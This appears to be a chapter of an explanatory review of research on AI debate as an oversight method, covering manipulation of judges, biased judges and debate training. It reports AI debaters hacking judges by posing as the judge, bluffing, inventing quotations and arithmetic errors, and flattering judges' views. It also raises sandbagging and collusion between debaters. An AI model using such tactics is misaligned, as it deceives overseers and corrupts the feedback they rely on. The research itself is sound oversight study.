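- Verbosity made the speeches longer and added one more supporting reason.
- Fallacies included false dilemmas, straw men and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon replaced ordinary words with technical or legal ones.

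The researchers applied each method to each side of each story and made two versions each time, for a total of 64 manipulated debates. They also included four debates without manipulation. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit.

The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the manipulation, and 50% when the second speaker did. The shift is half that difference, apart from rounding.

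No single method had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that presentation matters but little evidence about which tricks work. Part of the verbosity effect may not be bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason, which a careful judge could reasonably give some weight.

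Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, with that side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may come from two stories being easier than the others. The advantage for the first speaker is also surprising, because the AI judge in an earlier study by Carro and colleagues favoured the second.

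Judges chose the correct answer about 52% of the time, averaged over the two orders. The true answer therefore had almost no advantage in these debates that a trick could remove.

Two features of the design probably made the manipulations look stronger than they would be in a real debate. First, the researchers tested every manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. They rewrote the debates that failed until those passed too. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge.

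The more important limitation is that the opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain version. If one debater switched to a straw man, the other replied as if it hadn't. An opponent's main job is to point out such tricks, so the experiment measured how well a manipulation works when nobody exposes it.

The effects could well be larger elsewhere, because these debaters knew nothing about the individual judge and nobody had trained them on human verdicts. They also followed instructions to use a particular method, whereas a debater rewarded for winning could look for whatever works best.

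### Judges who already hold a belief

Experiments on one-sided biases need judges who have an opinion before the debate starts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. These judges assessed factual claims after talking to either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser.

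Debate improved accuracy and beat the single adviser by 4 to 10% across the two subjects. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on claims about COVID-19. Sceptical judges who had misjudged the claims also moved towards accurate views, gaining 4.7%. This is good evidence against the worst case in the patient's example, where every round makes a false belief stronger. The factor was above 1 on average even for sceptics, on subjects where people often refuse to change their minds.

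An improvement in sceptical judges' accuracy shows that debate helped them, but it is weaker evidence that telling the truth is the best way to win. If a group of judges goes from 30% to 35% correct, a debater would still win almost two debates in three by giving the false answer. Debate is truth-promoting with these judges only if more than half of them end up with the true answer.

In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy above 50%, from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of them began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges then read a debate on a narrower question, such as one about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A single adviser didn't help judges in a comparable group, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

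The researchers chose subjects that few people know much about, so most of these false beliefs were probably weak. A judge who has never thought about supersonic aircraft may guess wrong, but has no reputation or loyalty to protect. That may be why the gain was larger than it was for sceptics about COVID-19 and climate change, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The debaters also didn't know what the judge believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to those beliefs.

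AI judges did worse. Carro and colleagues included a general belief, either true or false, in some judges' instructions and recorded how often the judges chose the correct statement before and after the debate.

| AI judge | General belief in its instructions | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | true | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | false | 13.1% | 8.1% |
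| GPT-5.2 | false | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | false | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it started with, like the patient in the example who counts welcome arguments twice. A single adviser moved it away from that belief, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and lowering it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. This is possibly because a debate always gives a biased judge a well-made case for its belief, which a single adviser who disagrees does not provide.

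Debate corrected more of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than any other model's in the study, but a debater giving the false answer would still have beaten an honest one in about four debates out of five.

These figures may exaggerate how stubborn an AI judge would be in practice. Each model was told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model might have kept the false answer because it was following the first instruction rather than because it believed the answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This fits the earlier results with hidden stories.

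### Trusting the system under review

People who check an AI system's work often also believe that the system is usually right, which favours the answer it gives. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied 106 people in this position. Participants answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online. Half also received questions from the same model to guide their research.

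The extra guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, participants became more confident in the system's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for support and stop once they find it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and their odds of being right fell with each additional turn of conversation. The researchers suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy gives good scores because each can answer questions the other can't. It fails as oversight once the model is better than the person on every topic,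 because the person then never overrules it.

In a preliminary experiment, people who could only chat with the model were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the model's own 75%. Those who also read one AI argument for each answer reached 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test a multi-turn debate with replies, and they say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

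Debate can prevent a judge's trust in the system from favouring either side. When two copies of the same system disagree, the developer can hide which answer the system would have given if asked directly. The developer can't hide this when the judge has to decide whether to accept a particular output, such as a research paper the system has already written.

### When debaters know what the judge wants to hear

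Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of moral dilemmas and contested questions also tested which side language models choose when they know something about the judge. The researchers first found out what a model believed, then described to it a judge who would probably disagree. In one example, the model thought duty should come before retribution, so they described a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The model then picked a side to defend.

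The models tended to pick the side the described judge would favour rather than the side they believed, whether or not they expected to face an opponent. A judge biased towards one side rewards this choice, and the models made it without being trained to.

But the debaters may have chosen badly. The AI model that judged the debates had no such personality and followed an instruction to be objective, and debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. The experiment therefore shows that models will choose an answer to please a judge, but not that a vindictive judge would have rewarded them for it. Debates in front of judges who really held those opinions would be needed to test whether the loss in persuasiveness outweighs the gain from telling them what they want to hear. Debates on factual questions would be needed to test whether models give up the truth as readily as they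 give up an opinion.

### Can an honest opponent always expose a trick?

The usual reply to these worries is that a debater can exploit the judge's bias only if the opponent lets it happen. If one debater flatters the judge or hides a gap behind jargon, the other can point it out. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls the assumption behind this reply "defeaters have defeaters", where a defeater is an argument that shows what is wrong with another argument. The assumption is that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and so does any bad argument used to attack that explanation.

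A developer might train an AI system only to argue against bad proposals, but the system could learn to produce clever objections that convince people to reject almost anything. People would have no independent way to tell the real objections from the fake ones. An opponent can provide one if every fake objection has a weakness that someone can describe, which is why debate relies on that assumption.

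The assumption is plausible, because it is hard to imagine an argument that is bad for no describable reason. But the honest debater still has to find that reason, which obfuscated arguments prevent, and finish explaining it before time runs out. The judge then has to accept it, and a one-sided bias can prevent that even when the explanation is short.

Suppose the patient suspects that doctors refuse antibiotics to save money. The dishonest debater says, "They'll tell you it's a virus. That's what they say when they don't want to pay." The honest debater can explain exactly what is wrong with this, but has to mention that the illness is a virus. The patient takes that as confirmation of the accusation, so the correct explanation makes the honest debater less convincing.

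An honest debater can sometimes avoid challenging the belief directly. Instead of talking about viruses, the debater could ask how long the patient's colds lasted in years without antibiotics. If the patient remembers that those colds also ended within a week, the strongest evidence for the pills is gone, and the patient didn't have to trust a doctor. A capable debater who knows the judge's prejudices can look for an argument like this, just as the opponent looks for ways to exploit those prejudices. But there may not be one, or it may take more steps than the debate allows.

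When judges have no stake in the answer, their errors more often come from poor arguments for the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes of human judges in debates about texts they couldn't see. The judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most of the mistakes in debates happened because the honest debater performed badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters should prevent many of these mistakes, but it is less clear that they could persuade a judge who distrusts whatever the honest debater says.

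The detective experiment offers some evidence about exposing manipulation, although no debater in it did so. After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing the manipulation may have led judges to discount it, which would be encouraging, but because the questions came after the verdict, some people may have decided against a side first and then concluded that it was the biased one. Only 30% identified the right side and 11% the right kind of bias. An opponent who pointed out the manipulation would probably have raised both figures, and repeating the experiment with one could show how much of the 8.6 points would remain.

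A developer can also tell judges in advance what to disregard. In their work on training, Kenton and colleagues told the AI judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because a debater might cite theorems that don't exist. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make a judge consider the evidence, the logic and the replies separately. Researchers have proposed checklists for courtroom judges too. Liu and colleagues found that judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those judges may have been better at puzzles, so the result doesn't show that directing people to physical evidence would help. Instructions like these work best against symmetric biases, such as being swayed by jargon, because a judge can't follow an instruction to ignore a false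 belief without knowing which belief is false.

### Leading the judge to a blind spot

The experiments so far mostly used questions that the debaters hadn't picked, but a debater can also choose which arguments to make. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, warned in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

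Recursive debate doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a dishonest debater can think of 200 arguments for a false answer, each with exactly one false step, and the judge wrongly accepts only 1% of such steps. The honest debater always finds the false step and leads the judge to it. If the judge's errors on different steps are independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 arguments ends at a false step the judge will accept. A debater who knows the judge well enough will choose that argument. The judge's 99% accuracy on ordinary claims is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be on claims picked by a determined opponent.

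Carro and colleagues acknowledge that, because their debaters defended assigned statements, their results describe average cases rather than the worst claims an adversary could reach. They credit *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, June 2026) with arguing that the worst cases are crucial. *Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

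Splitting a question into subclaims can also create blind spots. UK AISI notes that a debater might define the same word differently in different subclaims. The argument would then look valid, and people who saw only the final subclaims might not notice the switch. UK AISI also expects moral and emotional biases to be less common in AI research and development than elsewhere, which is one reason to use debate there first. It still expects ordinary reasoning failures, and it leaves open how small the judges' systematic error has to be.

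### Whether a jury helps

Voudouris proposes that several people judge each debate. This helps if their errors are mostly unrelated, because the others are then unlikely to share one judge's blind spot. If they share a bias, combining their verdicts can make a wrong verdict more likely, as with the 101 judges who each had a 40% chance of being right.

Carro and colleagues' results fit this prediction fairly well. When the researchers combined human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had already learned from the debate.

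Discussion was slightly harmful in panels made up of copies of one AI model. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, but a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different personalities, judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected the wrong one 25.8% of the time, so discussion moved them towards the truth more often than away from it. These panels varied both the models and the personalities, so we don't know which made the difference. Larger panels were no more accurate than small ones.

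A jury of people from one profession or country may have the same problem as a panel of copies, since they could all share a belief that the debaters can exploit. To choose a better jury, a developer would need to know which beliefs those are and find people who disagree about them. That is possible for climate change, where opinions are well known, but much harder for a question that nobody has asked before.

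Confidence may help to identify unreliable verdicts. Across Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates and the debates that came before group discussion, 61.3% of human verdicts were right, rising to 74.0% among those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. UK AISI's list of research problems inspired by Irving and Askell's paper includes a related idea, giving more weight in training to answers that human raters are sure of. This should work when raters are confident because they followed the argument, but it could backfire when their confidence comes from bias. For example, the answers of a climate sceptic who feels certain would get more weight than those of a sceptic with doubts.

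## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Suppose a father marks his son's maths homework, although the son is better at maths. The father pays him a pound for every answer he accepts. The son can earn more by solving more problems correctly, or by working out what his father never checks. To keep the son honest, the father offers his daughter a pound for every answer she persuades him to reject. She might look for her brother's mistakes, or discover that her father gives in to anyone who argues for long enough.

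Training AI debaters on a judge's verdicts strengthens whatever wins, whether that is a sound argument or a trick. The first experiments suggested that pressure to persuade favours the truth. In later ones, both sides exploited the judge, and how much they did so depended heavily on the rules of the debate.

### Picking the most persuasive arguments

Researchers can imitate some of the effects of training with *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes several arguments and the researchers keep the one a judge is likely to find most convincing. The hidden-text study *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used this method with up to 16 versions of each argument. An AI judge then chose the right answer in 76% of debates, compared with 54% of consultancies and 48% of questions it answered alone.

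Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection and rewriting. They gave each debater two chess-style ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. If the first rating is *d* points higher, and the debater faces a copy of itself, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

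A rating lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. When debaters had higher overall ratings, the side with the right answer had a larger lead, so the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

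This result favored debate, but the honest debater had some advantages. Debaters could quote the hidden story, a tool marked the quotations that came from it, and the judge was told to trust only those. Each argument was limited to 150 words. Selection also only chooses among arguments a model would already write, whereas training can teach it new ones.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained one model to argue both sides of questions about hidden stories, making it more likely to produce arguments the judge had preferred. The judge became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had found no significant gain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the researchers, said that debate was the only format in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. He also thought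 the judge used by Khan and colleagues had been too easy to exploit in consultancy, which would exaggerate debate's advantage in their results.

A developer who trains a system through debate ultimately wants it to choose better answers. The debaters in both studies could learn only to argue better, because they had to defend whichever answer they were given.

### How a solver fools a judge on its own

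In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It chose its own answers to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, slightly more than the solver at the start, but the solver soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers to monitor the experiment, but not to calculate the rewards.

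They first trained the solver without a critic, rewarding it with the share of the judge's eight votes that it won. To detect hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0. The following invented figures describe a solver that gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

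| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 69% | 92% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.29 |

From the verdicts alone, the solver would seem to have improved enormously. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it detects hacking by either side.

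Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes wrote that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

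A second test suggests why the solver learned tricks so readily. When Kenton and colleagues trained it on only a fifth of the problems, it improved more easily at pleasing the judge on new problems than at solving them. They explain that the judge may have the same weakness on every problem, while the mathematics is different each time. If the father in the example trusts a confident tone, that tone will work on every page of the homework.

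Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those it accepted. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Models from other companies also accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel that accepted an answer only if models from three different families all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

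Zhou also worked out how far a judge's approval can exceed the truth:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. If a solver is right 20% of the time, its acceptance rate can be up to 80 percentage points too high. Zhou measured a gap of about 9 points for a solver that was right 84% of the time, where the maximum was 16. Hacking can therefore inflate the acceptance rate most on problems near the limit of the solver's ability, where a developer most needs reliable feedback.

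On these problems, the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer. It accepted about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when it tried. In a separate programming test, requiring this made things worse for a very small judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, so those problems need a different safeguard.

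### What the critic changed

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that competed for the same votes and had a length limit. The MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver stopped posing as the judge. The solver's accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

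The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from comparing three training runs without a critic to four with one. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

The results after the peak matter more. Accuracy declined without a critic but stayed close to its highest level with one. A developer who has the correct answers can stop training at the peak, but then doesn't need a judge. Other developers see only the reward, which kept rising long after the solver had started to get worse. Stopping at the wrong time would therefore reduce accuracy much more without a critic.

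The debate runs learned at a quarter of the usual rate, so some of this stability may have come from the solver taking longer to find the judge's weaknesses. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because in later tests with a weaker judge, adding another round of debate made the judge even more stable.

Kenton and colleagues also tested solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40%. Neither clearly improved after that. The tests showed no clear cycle of the kind Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which debaters become honest, forget how to attack lies and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues don't know why the solver levelled off below the 77.3% it could reach with correct answers.

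### Critics who win by talking

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the designers restrict what players can do.

A penalty that grew with every extra word enforced the word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, put claims in bold type and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

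The length limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can point out an arithmetic mistake in 50 words, but it may need several pages to explain why a proof relies on a theorem that doesn't apply. Debate training with short objections may therefore work best on errors that are quick to show, and leave the solver free to make errors that take longer to explain. The limit could be looser if long speeches didn't sway the judge.

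Even the restricted critic didn't become honest. It often found steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which was useful. But it also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won it a vote or two, but rarely a majority. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even though its instructions were to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Critics instructed to attack as strongly as possible ended up behaving the same way after training.

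One reason may be that this judge was hard to convince of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for saying whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but another critic, trained from the same model and rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, improved slowly. The judge may have tended to stick with its first verdict, which would fit Carro and colleagues' finding that most AI judges gained little from debate. Its votes may also have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

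Critics caused more problems in a smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Its solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver became more accurate at competition mathematics, and with this judge it did better with a critic than without one. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These tactics also worked on a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, but took longer to do so.

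The solver could keep improving while its judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those with higher rewards. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the solver learns to be correct. The same judge would be almost useless for checking finished work, the other use of debate in UK AISI's safety case sketch, because it would reject 90% of correct solutions.

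Both experiments show that a critic can help the solver, but they differ in how much it corrupts the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to how hard the problems were. They say the model in the smaller experiment had largely mastered its easier problems before training, and they think this is why its designers restricted how much it could write. The restriction left the solver room to improve, but real errors became rarer as it did. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates, so it has to attack correct solutions to win more. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems at its best, so the critic was still rewarded for looking for real errors.

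Two other differences between the experiments support the same explanation. DeepMind's judge could solve most of the problems, and when the researchers weakened the judge, their critic also became much less honest. The critic in the smaller experiment could write up to 768 tokens in a turn, perhaps 550 words, several times the longest limit at DeepMind. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, and the smaller experiment's main results come from a single run of each version. The very small models that Guan and Hou trained hardly learned anything, so they had little opportunity to hack the judge.

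### Whether the critic needs training

If training teaches critics to mislead, a developer might train only the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, examined this option in 2026 using best-of-N selection. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, the group had a language model write 50 solutions, 50 objections to each solution and 20 replies to each objection. After each exchange, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

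The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both favoured whatever the judge rewarded. If a solver draws *n* times from a pool of *N* answers and keeps the judge's favourite, an answer of rank *r* (where *N* is the judge's top choice) ends up as the selected one with probability

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 answers, ten draws include the top choice 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. If the top choice is wrong but convincing, the solver will win more often while giving fewer correct answers. This happened on the programming problems when there was no critic.

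Adding a critic that followed its instructions, with no selection among its objections, reversed the decline. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where the solver gained more from extra time to think than from a debate. Selecting the most effective objections made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three. In a follow-up, extra objections helped a lot when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all of them, but mostly added little when the researchers picked out the strongest.

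Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the solver and critic together, because in their early experiments training the solver with a fixed critic worked no better than training it without one, and sometimes worked worse.

These results may be compatible. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a fixed critic always overlooks and use that on every problem. In Arcadia's experiment, the solver only chose among 50 answers to one problem at a time and couldn't carry a trick over to the next problem. Arcadia acknowledges this limitation and suggests that training the critic may matter only once the solver has started to exploit the untrained one. The experiment also used so few problems that it could have missed a small benefit from training the critic.

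One of the group's published examples shows what kind of objection can be rewarded when objections are selected by their effect on the judge. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The solver had guessed a formula, and the critic tested it on a tiny network of three points in a row, starting from the middle one. The formula gives six moves for this network. In a weak objection, the critic also calculated six, found nothing wrong, and left the judge at 59% in the solver's favour. In a stronger one, the critic calculated four, said the formula was wrong, and brought the judge's figure down to zero.

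The second objection, which Arcadia presents as a successful counterexample, also gets its arithmetic wrong. The first move takes the walker to one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average, so the answer is five. The formula does fail on this network, so the judge reached the right verdict, but the critic won with a false calculation. If the formula had been correct, the same kind of mistake could have persuaded the judge to reject it. One example can't show how often this happens, but it's enough to show that a rise in correct verdicts needn't mean critics have learned to tell the truth.

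Arcadia's critics also had no private space to think before writing. They often raised several supposed flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. Letting critics reason privately first may therefore help honest critics more than selecting the most effective objections does.

### Letting the solver reply

If critics win by making things up, the solver could expose them in a reply. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply did not help the normal judge, because the judge's performance was not declining without replies. Similarly, the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study reached nearly the same verdicts with or without rebuttals.

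A reply did help when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it more. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

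In these debates, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The solver's reply also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with the reply than without it. In the homework example, the father may learn something from his children's argument if it makes him look at the page again.

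This is moderately encouraging for the case that matters most, where the judge is much weaker than the debaters. But the weak judge was assessing mathematics, and a false quotation from a short solution is easy to check. In a dispute about whether a policy is fair or a research plan is promising, the judge may have nothing so definite to check. All the training experiments here used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to measure the hacking. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be substantially harder to tell from sound ones when there is no clear right answer.

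### Debaters told to mislead, and debaters who hold back

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct a solver that had been told to give wrong answers. At first the solver obeyed, making unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction. Its accuracy eventually peaked at a level similar to that of a solver with normal instructions, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

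With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict whatever the solver had done. The results were less reassuring. This critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed throughout, and training didn't stop it because the judge kept accepting its claims. Training thus removed dishonesty only where it lost debates. The solver still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic. The test is also mild, as Kenton and colleagues say, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier to train away than a goal acquired in earlier training.

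Competition for a fixed reward may no longer expose errors if the debaters also have other goals. Two copies of one model might agree to leave each other's errors alone if both aim to protect the same false answer. A debater could also hold back during training without any such agreement. Training can strengthen only the arguments that a debater tries, so a critic that never attacks claims on a certain subject will never be rewarded for doing so. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to build debaters that persistently underperform only on some topics, so that researchers could study this behaviour. A developer who sees only the verdicts would see a debater that seems weak on those topics, whether or not it is holding back.

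## When debate takes too long

An extra reply can make a weak judge more reliable, and a jury can catch what one person would miss, but both make a debate slower and more expensive. A judge with a deadline may have to do without them.

Suppose a buyer has until Friday to sign for a house with a crack in its back wall. One surveyor says the ground is sinking, and another says the plaster has shrunk. Their debate has four costs:

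- *Rounds* are the exchanges it takes to reach something the buyer can check, such as whether the crack continues into the brick.
- *The judge's time* is how long the buyer spends reading, asking questions and deciding.
- *The debaters' work* is the surveyors' investigation. For AI debaters, it is computation.
- *Delay* is the wait before the buyer can act. Reading a gauge across the crack takes a minute, but the gauge has to stay there for months to show movement.

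Reducing the work in one part of a debate often adds work in another. For example, the buyer may need only a minute to decide if the surveyors spend a week finding the one photograph that matters.

### Stopping after the first round

Without a debate, the buyer's verdict is whatever they already thought about cracks. After one round, the buyer has heard two speeches, but neither surveyor has answered the other. A debate that stops this early mostly reproduces the judge's first impression, so speed and reliability conflict most when that impression is wrong.

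Some questions need only one round of debate, like those about the programs and puzzles in the study by Elasky and colleagues, where rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. A fixed number of rounds will waste time on questions like these and end the debate too early on others.

The alternative is to let the judge choose when to stop, as Michael and colleagues did in their debates about hidden stories. Judges often stopped too soon, so the researchers suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge changes sides. Their scoring rule, which subtracts a little for each extra round, also shows whether continuing was worthwhile. A judge who said "50%" at the start and left would have scored −1. Only debates between people did better than that on average, at −0.89. Debates between copies of GPT-4 averaged −1.20, and consultancy with a person averaged −1.24.

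The penalty for extra rounds only partly explains consultancy's poor result. It lowered the average score by at most about 0.2 points, so even without it, judges would have scored slightly worse than if they had admitted ignorance. They were usually right, but skilled consultants led them into many confident mistakes, which the scoring penalizes heavily.

### What a verdict costs in human time

Few debate studies report how many minutes a verdict takes. Liu and colleagues paid judges of their detective debates $4.50 for a session they expected to last 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. The session included a practice round and questionnaires, so judging the debate should have taken less time. Even so, the researchers cut the planned bonus for a correct verdict from $1 to 50 cents to save money.

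Sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, which takes four or five minutes to read. The judges also had to write questions and wait for replies. The researchers collected 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants between February and August 2023, and took almost a year to go from the first pilots to final results.

Training could require far more verdicts than that. Suppose a developer wants human verdicts on one million debates. At 15 minutes each, they take 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours. At $18 an hour, they cost $4.5 million. Other assumptions change the total a great deal:

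| Judging for one million debates | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 5 minutes, $18 an hour | 83,000 | 42 | $1.5 million |
| One person, 15 minutes, $18 an hour | 250,000 | 125 | $4.5 million |
| Three people, 15 minutes each, $18 an hour | 750,000 | 375 | $13.5 million |
| One specialist, an hour, $100 an hour | 1,000,000 | 500 | $100 million |

A large AI company could afford $4.5 million, but it would also need 500 people judging full time for about three months. The company would need a constant supply of unfamiliar topics too, because, as Michael and colleagues point out, judges learn about a subject as they go. After enough debates about medicine, a judge can no longer stand in for someone who knows much less than the debaters. The money also wouldn't guarantee reliable verdicts, since judges paid at this rate were right only about half the time in the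 detective debates, where some speeches were deliberately manipulative.

Giving judges less time would probably lower their accuracy. Michael and colleagues let judges read for as long as they liked, yet in 38% of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. But some of the time spent judging does little good. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, group discussions added three to ten minutes per debate without improving accuracy. A developer who wants several opinions can skip the discussion and count votes.

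### Replacing people with AI judges

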